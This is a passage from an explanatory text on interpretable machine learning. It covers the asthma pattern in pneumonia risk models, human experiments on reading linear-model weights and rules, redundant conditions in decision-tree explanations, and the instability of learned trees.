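The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor. But Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that on reflection they decided the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight away, often to intensive care. People with asthma probably also notice breathing problems and seek help sooner. The faster and more aggressive treatment worked so well that patients with asthma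 died less often than other patients.

A model that learned this pattern could have recommended sending asthmatic patients home, denying them the treatment that kept their risk low. Accuracy figures could not reveal this danger, because patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set. A low predicted risk for asthmatics was therefore correct for them too, and a model without the pattern would probably have scored slightly worse. Caruana adds that the pattern would not be an error in a model that an insurer used to forecast costs, so whether it needed fixing depended on how the predictions would be used.

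The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They were sure the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, although they could not inspect them to check. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression instead. Its weight for asthma was also negative, but they could change it by hand.

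### The repair and a later look

The 2015 model has 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs of features. It contains the asthma pattern and also gives a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed these two other patterns, so the worry about undiscovered patterns was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues suspect that both patterns, like the asthma one, arose because the patients received earlier and more aggressive care.

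The curves also revealed an oddity in the records. The model barely distinguishes between heart rates from 40 to 120, and the researchers found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The dataset lists a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, which means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal.

To repair the model, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because each term averages zero, deleting one doesn't bias the predictions as a whole. But it treats asthma as irrelevant, which the doctors believed was wrong. Choosing a better value is harder, because the data don't show what happens to asthmatic patients who stay at home. Caruana warns against removing asthma from the data before training. A likely reason is that part of the pattern would then appear in the terms for related features, such as wheezing, where it would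 be harder to find.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) returned to the pneumonia data, which came from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. After adjusting for the other recorded risk factors, they found that the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. Other types of model gave similar results, so the pattern isn't specific to additive models. The explanation that treatment caused it still comes mainly from doctors.

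The researchers could compare another curve with treatment records. In intensive-care data from a single hospital, the risk of death was highest for patients with moderately raised creatinine (3–5 mg/dL), a sign of poor kidney function, and fell at higher levels, where kidney function is worse. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with moderate levels might benefit from treatment that doctors now give mostly to the sickest, but say that prospective studies are needed to establish the cause. Long-standing kidney failure may explain some of the fall, since people who have it can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill.

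### An error in an earthquake model

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) give a recent example outside medicine in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground when an earthquake makes wet soil behave like a liquid. The researchers trained an additive model with pair terms on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, 3,055 of which had spread. The model used five features, including groundwater depth and the strength of the shaking, and classified 80% of the test sites correctly.

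The groundwater curve was negative at depths of less than 0.7 metres, so very shallow groundwater lowered the predicted risk. It should raise the risk, because more of the soil is saturated. When Hsiao and colleagues looked for the cause, they found only 21 training sites with groundwater that shallow, and only two of these had spread. They think something missing from the data, such as soil type, protected the others.

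They replaced the implausible parts of the curves with ones that followed the expected physical trend, which lowered accuracy by 4–5%. The 21 sites are less than half a percent of the training data, so a loss of that size suggests the edits also changed predictions at many other sites. Some of those changes may have removed patterns that were real in Christchurch, and it would take data from another earthquake to tell whether the edited model predicts better.

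## Do people understand a model better when they can see its parts?

The loan tree and the pneumonia curves show how much a careful reader could learn from a model's parts, but experiments are needed to find out how much people do learn. These experiments measure at least three outcomes: how well people predict the model's output, how well they notice when that output is wrong, and how well they make their own decisions with the model's help. In a well-known series of experiments on apartment prices, seeing a model's weights made people better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its mistakes, and left their own decisions almost unchanged.

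### Two weights or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited online in the United States. The participants were laypeople. They estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, with a linear model to help them. The simpler version of the model had two features:

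price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A second version kept these numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features and with its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two versions' predictions were the same for all but one apartment, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

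Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The first ten new apartments were ordinary, and the average results for them were as follows.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the prediction | Error in own estimate |
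|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the model's two weights made guesses 36% closer to its output than people who had the same model with its weights hidden. But people who saw eight weights did worse than either group that saw none, even though they could see the whole formula.

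Even the best group had an average error of $132,000, although the two-feature formula is simple enough to work out by hand. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it gives $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000. The size of the error suggests that many people made a rough estimate instead of doing the calculation. A model can therefore be simulatable in Lipton's sense even if its users don't go through the steps.

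Seeing the weights did not help people make better use of the model. The model's average error on these ten apartments was about $180,000, and participants would have done best to copy its predictions, but every group's estimates differed from those predictions by around $150,000. The researchers had expected people who saw a model with two visible weights to follow it more closely than people who saw one with eight hidden weights, but they found no significant difference. Having a model cut the error in people's estimates by more than a quarter, while seeing the two weights changed it by $1,000.

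People who could see the model's two weights rated their confidence in its predictions only a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature model. They didn't act on this extra confidence, and the difference almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with other people.

### Three bathrooms in a small apartment

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. One of them, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model prices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size. This flaw is easy to see in the formula, and the researchers thought that people who could see the weights would be better at correcting it.

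People who had seen the weights did worse, staying closer to the model's figure. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations when calculated from the published test statistic. In a second experiment, 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as high, closer to the American median, and the effect was about 0.34 standard deviations. Unfamiliarity with New York prices therefore does not explain the effect.

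The other unusual apartment was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. In both experiments, people without a model came closer to the true price than people with one. Among people with a model, seeing its weights led to larger errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Participants may also have stayed close to their guess of the model's price, which was still in view when they made their own estimate. People who knew the weights correctly guessed that the model would give a high price, and this may have pulled their own estimates up. People without the weights wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed lower, which would have pulled their estimates towards a sensible price.

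In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. On this measure too, the researchers found no significant difference between people who used a model with two visible weights and people who used one with eight hidden weights. Telling participants that the hidden model was a human expert made no significant difference either. But this time people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the two bad predictions. They had already looked at each apartment without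 a model, and at the end they could see their own first estimate of the price.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, separated the two explanations. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, so a guess could not influence them. They saw the 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms and a 350-square-foot one, also with three bathrooms, which the model prices at $1.14 million. Half of them also saw a red message with a request to take into account the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

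Without the message, people again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices when they saw its weights, by roughly 0.37 standard deviations for the first apartment and 0.35 for the second. With the message, the difference was zero for the first apartment and about 0.16 for the second, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample this size. The message also improved people's corrections overall.

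The harm in the group without the message suggests that the guesses alone did not cause it. The researchers think the message's effect supports their explanation that visible weights overload people. That is plausible, but besides restoring attention, the message described what was odd about the apartment and what to do about it. Showing people a screen with just as many numbers, but ones unrelated to the model, would test more directly whether clutter is the cause.

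### Checking a model and using it

The experiments covered one linear model and one task. People who used the two-feature version could see six facts that it ignored, and may have thought it crude. As in Molnar's house-price example, the eight-feature version gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, which some participants may have mistaken for an error. The results might be different with small trees or expert users.

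The researchers themselves used the weights to find mistakes. They designed the unusual apartments after seeing from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule had also been examining a model for faults. Both groups had time to do this, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Visible weights can help people check a model before it is used, though they can also distract people who rely on it for individual cases.

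Expertise doesn't reliably prevent people from trusting an interpretability tool too much. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists who worked with additive models in the software package InterpretML overtrusted the tool and misused it.

For everyday users, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until someone asks for them, having people make their own estimate first, and warning them about unusual cases. Their third and fourth experiments give some support to the last two ideas, but they did not test hiding the weights.

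### What makes a readable model hard to follow

The poor results with eight weights fit earlier work on trees and rules, most of which measured how well people could apply a model. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) define one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. They also review the evidence that a model's size affects how comprehensible it is.

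Huysmans and colleagues (2011) were among the first to test the common assumption that smaller models are easier to understand. They studied several formats, including trees and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the outcome for each. With larger models, people gave more wrong answers, took longer and felt less sure. They concluded that beyond some level of complexity a model stops being useful in practice, even if its format is readable. However, the link between size and difficulty was weaker in parts of the study, and Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that Huysmans and colleagues did not report whether participants knew anything about the subject. Ignorance of the subject could have made the large models harder to understand.

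Piltaver and colleagues (2016) measured how long people took to do different tasks with decision trees, such as classifying a case, explaining a classification or discovering something from the tree, and how the times varied with the tree's structure. They too found a clear relationship between complexity and difficulty. Testing several tasks is useful because classifying a case involves only one path through a tree, while discovering something about the model may require comparing many.

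A model's complexity depends on more than its number of conditions. Lage and colleagues (2019) varied the size of a set of if-then rules, how often the same terms came up, and how many new concepts a reader had to learn. The size of the set and the number of new concepts both affected how well laypeople could predict the rules' output. Suppose the lender defines "strained" as having missed a payment and owing more than 40% of income, and uses the term in other rules. Those rules are shorter, but the reader has to remember the definition or look it up. Shortening a model by replacing conditions with new terms may therefore not make it easier to use.

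### Following a tree without knowing what it means

A recent experiment tested the most basic skill, following the path through a tree. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a neural network to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, then trained a decision tree to imitate it as a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for a complex one. They gave 50 people the tree and the feature values for four game situations, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

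Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but their experiment supports only a weaker claim. All participants worked with the same tree for the same game, and no group had a different model or one they couldn't see. The experiment therefore can't show that seeing the tree made people better at predicting its actions, or that a tree is easier to follow than a formula.

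The features are a bigger problem. Another neural network had compressed the game's images into 16 numbers, and nobody has described what any of them stands for. In an example from the paper, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the tree chooses action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow this path, but they still won't know whether the tree was avoiding a ghost or heading for a pellet. In Lipton's terms, the tree is simulatable but not decomposable.

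Readers can't answer the published questions from the published tree, so it is also unclear what participants were following. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the tree begins by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The researchers acknowledge that the features lack meaning and propose to look for ones that people can name. They also trained trees for a lunar landing game, whose features are physical quantities such as vertical speed and angle. An experiment with one of those trees could test whether people understand what the model is doing, in addition to whether they can tell which branch comes next.

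### Are shorter rules more believable?

People who understand a rule still have to decide whether to accept it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more plausible than another if users are more likely to accept it, and they distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility. A model that gives the same prediction for everyone is easy to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

Earlier studies had suggested that people don't always prefer short explanations. Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts preferred a different kind of model that showed a weight for every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models for two datasets. The students found the larger models more comprehensible for a dataset on labour, which they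 were likely to know something about, but preferred the smaller ones for a less familiar dataset on contact lenses. These were stated preferences, so they don't show that the students could apply the larger models more accurately.

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed participants pairs of computer-generated rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Participants said which rule in each pair they found more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. One rule was longer, but both performed similarly on the data. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible from its odour alone, while the long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

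The first experiment produced 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs. The researchers calculated a rank correlation between the difference in length and the preference, where a positive value means people tended to favour longer rules. It was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, and close to zero for traffic (0.05) and films (−0.01). Shorter rules had no advantage in any of the four subjects, and people preferred longer ones in two.

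One possible reason is that people misunderstood the word "and". In ordinary English, "friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other, but in a rule, "and" means that every condition must hold. For a second experiment, the researchers added questions to the entry quiz that people could answer correctly only if they understood "and" in the logical sense. Among those who passed, the correlation for cities disappeared (−0.03), but for mushrooms it was still 0.28. However, the share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the second experiment's participants may have differed from the first's in more than their understanding of "and".

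Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules with the conjunction fallacy, an error in reasoning about probability. In the classic experiment, participants read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

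The comparison is limited because the extra conditions in a rule come before the word "then". If every mushroom with a certain odour is edible, then every mushroom with that odour and a smooth stalk is edible too. A rule with added conditions covers fewer cases and makes a more cautious claim, so finding it more believable isn't necessarily a mistake. This argument doesn't apply to pairs like the one above, where the two rules use different conditions. Long rules may also be convincing because they describe more of what is typical of a category. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" identifies elephants, but adding their size, grey skin, tusks and big ears gives a much better idea of the animal.

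A third experiment bears directly on decision trees that print the number of cases in each leaf. Using the film rules, the researchers told participants how many films matched each rule and what percentage of them it classified correctly. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the longer one for 53% of 55 films. The second percentage rests on far fewer films, so it is much less reliable. Across the 160 judgments, preferences rose with the percentage (a correlation of 0.24) but had no significant relationship with the number of films (−0.08). Many readers of the loan tree may likewise look only at the percentages in its leaves.

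### Transparent to whom?

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, offer a general account of why visible parts so often fail to help. They argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. Somebody still has to reason about the parts, and whether they succeed depends on the situation and on what they already know. In an earlier paper, Sokol and Flach had put this into a formula:

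explainability = reasoning (transparency | context)

Engineers and specialists may find a model easy to read even when the people it affects cannot understand it. Calling a model interpretable is therefore incomplete without naming the audience.

A reader may only have to follow a procedure, such as tracing a path to a leaf, or may need background knowledge and some ingenuity. The *Ms. Pac-Man* participants only had to follow a procedure. To see that a bathroom weight of $350,000 will fail for a tiny apartment with three bathrooms, a person has to think about homes as well as the formula.

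Readers can also reason wrongly from an accurate diagram. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in which people looked at a decision tree and had to name its most important feature. They tended to choose the feature tested first, which isn't always the most important. The loan tree, for example, tests missed payments first, but a refusal depends just as much on debt.

The apartment experiments give good support to the claim that transparency isn't sufficient for comprehension. Whether it is necessary depends on what comprehension means. Participants who never saw a weight learned enough from ten examples to predict the model better than people who saw all eight weights. Sokol and Vogt themselves accept that a method can probe a model from outside and give true statements about its behavior, such as which change to an input would reverse a decision, although each statement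 covers only one case. In Räz's terms, people can learn something about the function a model computes without seeing its parts, but they can't learn the model's workings that way. If comprehension means knowing the workings, transparency is necessary more or less by definition.

Sokol and Vogt still see a use for readable models. If a tree is too large for people to take in, software can use its structure to produce a short explanation, for example by comparing two neighbouring leaves. This explanation is exact because it comes from the tree itself, even though a separate program wrote it. The lender could give its risk analysts the whole loan tree and tell a refused applicant only that she would have got the loan with debts of 40% of her income or less. She would learn less about the model than the analysts, but she would not have to find the relevant leaf herself.

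## Does the path through a tree give the reason for a prediction?

The path through a decision tree leads to the prediction, but it often contains conditions that made no difference. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows this, and the employment test in the loan tree, which never changes a decision, is one example. The finding challenges the usual way of explaining a prediction, which is to list the conditions the input met on its way to a leaf. Small trees have short paths, so every prediction seems to come with a short explanation, and this is much of the reason people call trees interpretable.

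### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

One of their examples is a textbook tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a post. It predicts "skips" for any long post and "reads" for a short post that starts a new thread. For a short follow-up, it predicts "reads" if the author is known and "skips" otherwise.

A short follow-up by a known author therefore has three conditions on its path. But the tree would still have predicted "reads" if the post had started a new thread. A short post and a known author are together enough for that prediction. Neither is enough alone, because the tree predicts "skips" for long posts and for follow-ups by unknown authors.

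To state this exactly, let κ(x) be the class that the tree predicts for an input x, and let v be the input in question, with κ(v) = c. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. The features on a path always form a sufficient set, but some of them may be unnecessary.

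A contrastive explanation answers a different question, namely what would have to change for the prediction to be different. It is a set D of features, again with none to spare, for which

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside D, and κ(x) ≠ c

The short follow-up by a known author has two contrastive explanations, its length and its author. Changing either is enough to get "skips".

Every sufficient reason contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If a sufficient reason shared no features with some contrastive explanation, we could change the prediction by changing the features in that explanation, without changing any in the sufficient reason. That would contradict the definition of sufficiency.

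An input can also have more than one sufficient reason, so even a path with no unnecessary tests may give only one of them. For a long follow-up by an unknown author, the path ends after the first test, because "long" is sufficient for "skips". But a follow-up by an unknown author is skipped at any length, so those two features are also sufficient. Someone who saw only the path might shorten the post and be surprised that the prediction stayed the same.

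### A path with one useful condition

Izza and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much of a path can be unnecessary. Their proof uses a function of m yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if any of them is 1:

f(x₁, …, xₘ) = x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ

An alarm panel sounds if any of its m smoke detectors reads 1. Whichever detector a decision tree tests first, a 1 settles the output, while a 0 leaves the same problem with m − 1 detectors. The tree therefore has to keep testing until it finds a 1 or has tested every detector. So every tree that computes this function correctly, without pointless tests, has a single long branch with m tests and m + 1 leaves, regardless of the order in which it tests the detectors.

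Suppose there are twenty detectors and only the one that the tree tests last has gone off. The path has twenty conditions, and nineteen of them state that some detector is off. The sufficient reason is only the last condition, that the final detector is on. With a thousand detectors, 999 conditions would be unnecessary. A better training algorithm can't shorten the path, because the smallest possible tree for this function has the same long path.

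If no detector has gone off, on the other hand, all twenty conditions are necessary, since any one detector could have changed the output.

The proof concerns the worst case, and how often it occurs depends on the inputs. If each detector were on half the time, independently of the others, fewer than one input in a million would take the path with nineteen unnecessary conditions. If exactly one detector goes off at a time and each is equally likely, the average path to an alarm has 10.5 conditions, of which only one is necessary.

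### How much of a real path is unnecessary?

Izza and colleagues used two programs to train trees on 67 public datasets. Interpretable AI (IAI) is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) is a well-known older program that tends to grow deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had at least one unnecessary feature.

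The researchers give details of 30 of the IAI trees, and 27 of them had paths with unnecessary features. Within those paths, each tree's average share of unnecessary features was between 17% and 45%, or one to three features in a path of six. The worst case was a tree for rating cars, in which 19 of the 22 paths had unnecessary features, and one path needed only a fifth of its features.

The paths with unnecessary features covered an average of 20.1% of all possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI, and 89% and 98% in the worst trees. In a typical tree, most possible inputs take a path without unnecessary features. These percentages count every combination of feature values equally, so the share of real cases could be higher or lower.

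Trees optimised for small size did no better. Izza and colleagues examined four published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, which look for the best balance between few errors and few leaves. Between 55% and 75% of the paths had unnecessary features. As the alarm example shows, a tree with the fewest possible leaves can still have long paths in which few features matter. Optimisation may still help somewhat, since *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports less redundancy in IAI's optimised trees than in trees from scikit-learn.

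The researchers also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and every one had at least one path with an unnecessary feature. In one of them, the heart-attack tree from the 1984 CART book, two of the four paths do. For an older patient with a fast heart rhythm, the path includes blood pressure above the threshold, but the tree would also have classified this patient as high-risk if the pressure had been below it.

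A condition can be unnecessary only if at least two leaves have the same prediction. This is true of any tree with two classes and more than two leaves, so it isn't surprising that such small trees are affected. In Loh's iris tree, each of the three leaves predicts a different species, so every condition is necessary. Every condition in the loan tree is also necessary for explaining the estimated risk, which differs at all four leaves. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* found almost none of this redundancy in trees that predict numbers, because two leaves rarely have exactly the same value.

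### Removing the unnecessary conditions

One of the OSDT trees classifies tic-tac-toe boards as 0 or 1. Its five features are whether player X holds the centre and whether X holds each of the four corners. Three of its eight paths lead to 0.

| Path to 0 | Centre | Top left | Bottom right | Bottom left | Top right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | not tested | not tested |
| B | no | no | yes | no | no |
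| C | no | yes | not tested | no | no |

Suppose X holds the bottom right and top right corners but not the other three squares. The tree tests all five squares and outputs 1. To shorten this path, we remove its conditions one at a time. After each removal, we check whether the remaining conditions still rule out every path to 0. If they don't, we put the condition back.

1. Without the centre, X's bottom right corner still rules out path A, and X's top right corner rules out B and C. The centre can go.
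2. Without the top left, the same two corners still rule out all three paths, so this condition can go too.
3. Without the bottom right, nothing rules out path A any more. This condition has to stay.
4. Without the bottom left, all three paths are still impossible, so it can go.
5. Without the top right, path B becomes possible, so this condition has to stay.

Two of the five conditions remain: X holds the bottom right and the top right squares. Izza and colleagues confirm that these two are enough by checking that the tree predicts 1 for all eight combinations of the other three squares.

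One pass over the conditions is enough, because if removing a condition opens a path to 0, removing it later, when fewer conditions are left, will open that path too. Each check takes at most one walk through the tree, so the total work grows no faster than the number of features multiplied by the number of nodes. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) uses essentially the same procedure: it fixes the chosen features, cuts the branches they exclude, and checks whether all the remaining leaves give the same prediction. In the experiments by Izza and colleagues, removing the redundancy from a whole IAI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train it.

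The method removes conditions from the reason until no more can be removed, but a different order of removal may give a shorter reason. Finding the shortest is a much harder problem. The method also considers only conditions on the path. If X holds all four corners but not the centre, the path tests the centre, the top left and the bottom left, and the method reduces these conditions to the two corners. The top right and bottom right together are also sufficient, as are two other pairs of corners.

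A single prediction can have an enormous number of sufficient reasons. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) constructs trees in which every six additional nodes double the number of sufficient reasons for one input. With 21 nodes there are eight reasons, and with 6,003 nodes there are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, too many to list. Finding one reason in the largest tree took under four minutes on a laptop.

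### Are trees still interpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability requires succinct explanations. They worry, for example, that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

The path correctly records what the tree did and gives a true rule, but this doesn't mean that each condition on it mattered. In Räz's terms, the path belongs to the model's workings, while a sufficient reason is a fact about the function it computes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that two trees with the same predictions have the same sufficient reasons, even if their paths differ. An auditor checking that the software applied the tests correctly needs the path. A refused applicant needs a sufficient reason to learn what the refusal depended on, or a contrastive explanation to learn what to change. *Formally Explaining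 Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) treats direct explanations, which follow the path, as a separate type from sufficient and contrastive ones.

The other reply is that the repair takes little computation. Izza and colleagues accept this, and even suggest that it justifies the informal belief that trees are interpretable. The repair is also exact, but a program finds the reason instead of the reader. The experiments measured trees and did not test people, so it is unknown how often readers could find the reason unaided. Comparing the four leaves of the loan tree is easy, but it would be much harder with the tree that Ghiasi and colleagues proposed in 2020 for diagnosing coronary artery disease, in which one path has 19 tests and at least ten are unnecessary.

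The conclusion also depends on what counts as a succinct explanation. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) calls a model interpretable if every decision has a short explanation, whether or not the model displays it. Trees with a small depth limit meet this definition, because no path, shortened or not, is longer than the limit. According to the paper, they are the only common models that do. Linear classifiers, random forests, rule lists and neural networks may need explanations whose length grows in proportion to the number of features.

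This is a better standard for judging a type of model, since it depends on whether short reasons exist at all. The redundancy results are a good argument against presenting the raw path as the reason, but they don't show that small trees are hard to understand.

The definition of sufficiency counts every combination of feature values as possible, which is a weakness. If a tree tests both age and years in a job, a condition may stay in the explanation only because it rules out an impossible case, such as an 18-year-old with ten years' service. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method that accepts rules about impossible combinations, but someone has to supply the rules.

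### Rule lists and whole-tree formulas

*No silver bullet* (2023) extends the argument to rule lists. It calls a model comprehensible if a person can find a sufficient reason by inspecting it, without using a program. With a rule list, the obvious answer is the conditions of the rule that applies, but this can be wrong as well as too long. In one example, a rule outputs 0 if features 2, 4 and 6 are all 1. These conditions are not sufficient, because an earlier rule outputs 1 when features 1 and 3 are both 1. A correct explanation must also include a condition that prevents the earlier rule from applying, such as feature 3 being 0. With that condition included, feature 2 is unnecessary.

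The study tested a procedure simple enough for a person to follow. It starts with the conditions of the rule that applied and, for each earlier rule with a different prediction, adds the first feature that ruled it out. On the worst-affected dataset, about 50% of the resulting conditions were unnecessary on average. The corresponding figure for paths in IAI trees was about 60%.

Contrastive explanations are even harder for rule lists. With a tree, a program can check each leaf that has a different prediction to see which features would have to change to reach it. With a list, the new input has to satisfy one rule without satisfying any of the rules above it. The study proves that even deciding whether any change would alter the prediction is NP-complete, like finding the best tree of a given size. But for the lists in the experiments, software checked each explanation for redundancy in a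 fraction of a second.

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) accepts that paths contain redundant conditions but still regards trees as interpretable. It proposes rewriting the whole tree as a minimal list of alternatives, each of which is sufficient for the prediction and has no unnecessary conditions. The tic-tac-toe tree would become a rule that outputs 1 if X holds the centre, or if X holds the top left or bottom right corner and also the bottom left or top right. This rule is easier to remember than seven tests, and it doesn't suggest that one corner matters more because the tree tests it first.

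The rewritten form is also useful when data are missing. Suppose a tree outputs 1 only if two features are both 1, and the first one it tests is missing. Someone who follows the path gets stuck at that test, even if the other feature is 0 and the output must therefore be 0. McTavish and colleagues randomly removed half of the feature values from four datasets. For trees of depth three, the rewritten form gave a definite prediction in 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did.

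Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that the rewriting can take exponentially long. On trees they had designed to be difficult, the software that McTavish and colleagues use took 46 minutes for a tree with 39 nodes and had not finished one with 45 nodes after more than 41 hours. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's own method found a single sufficient reason in a tree of 1,203 nodes in 1.7 seconds. McTavish and colleagues had pointed out that the rewriting is efficient for trees with few leaves, which are also the trees whose complete formula a person might want to read. For a large tree, shortening one path at a time is safer, but each shortened path explains only the inputs that take that path.

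## Does the structure of a learned tree tell us anything about the world?

The loan tree tests missed payments first and never tests postcode. These facts about the tree don't establish that, among borrowers, missed payments are the best warning sign of default, that postcode is unrelated to default, or that people default because they have fallen behind. Many different trees would have fitted the same 1,000 loans about equally well, and they all describe patterns in the records without showing what produced them.

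### Two wrong records

Suppose the lender also knows who was overdrawn in the last year. Of the 300 borrowers who were, 119 defaulted, compared with 81 of the other 700. Overdrafts are almost as good a first test as missed payments, but missed payments score slightly higher, so the algorithm puts them first.

Then an auditor finds that two of the defaults were clerical errors and that the borrowers had repaid. Both borrowers had missed a payment, and neither had been overdrawn. The correction changes how much each candidate for the first test reduces Gini impurity, as follows.

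| Records | Missed payment | Overdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0343 | 0.0332 |
| After one correction | 0.0335 | 0.0335 |
| After both corrections | 0.0327 | 0.0338 |

The overdraft test now comes first and divides the borrowers into different groups. The algorithm then scores every remaining candidate test again within those groups. A debt threshold of 40% was the best test for people who had missed a payment, but it may not be the best for people who were overdrawn, some of whom never missed one. The new tree may have a different debt threshold or not use debt at all. Two errors in other people's files could therefore change the reason a refused applicant is given, from her missed payment to her overdraft, even if the new tree is just as accurate as the old one.

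### How often trees change

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, used records of patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, to predict whether the tumour would come back within five years. The standard method produced a tree of depth four using five features from half of the training data, but a tree of depth two using two features from all of it, so a doctor who had learned the first tree would have had to learn a new one.

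To measure such changes, they pair up the paths of two trees to minimize the total difference in thresholds and predictions, and add a penalty for unpaired paths. The two sarcoma trees were 11.2% apart, where 100% is the greatest possible distance for trees of depth four. That distance is larger than it sounds, because letting a tree's thresholds vary by an average of 50% gave a distance of only about 12.5%.

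How much a tree changes depends on how much the data change. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) reports an average instability, on its own measure, of 0.002 when the researchers left out a single record and 0.317 when they used bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample contains as many records as the original data, drawn at random with repeats allowed, so it usually leaves out more than a third of the original records.

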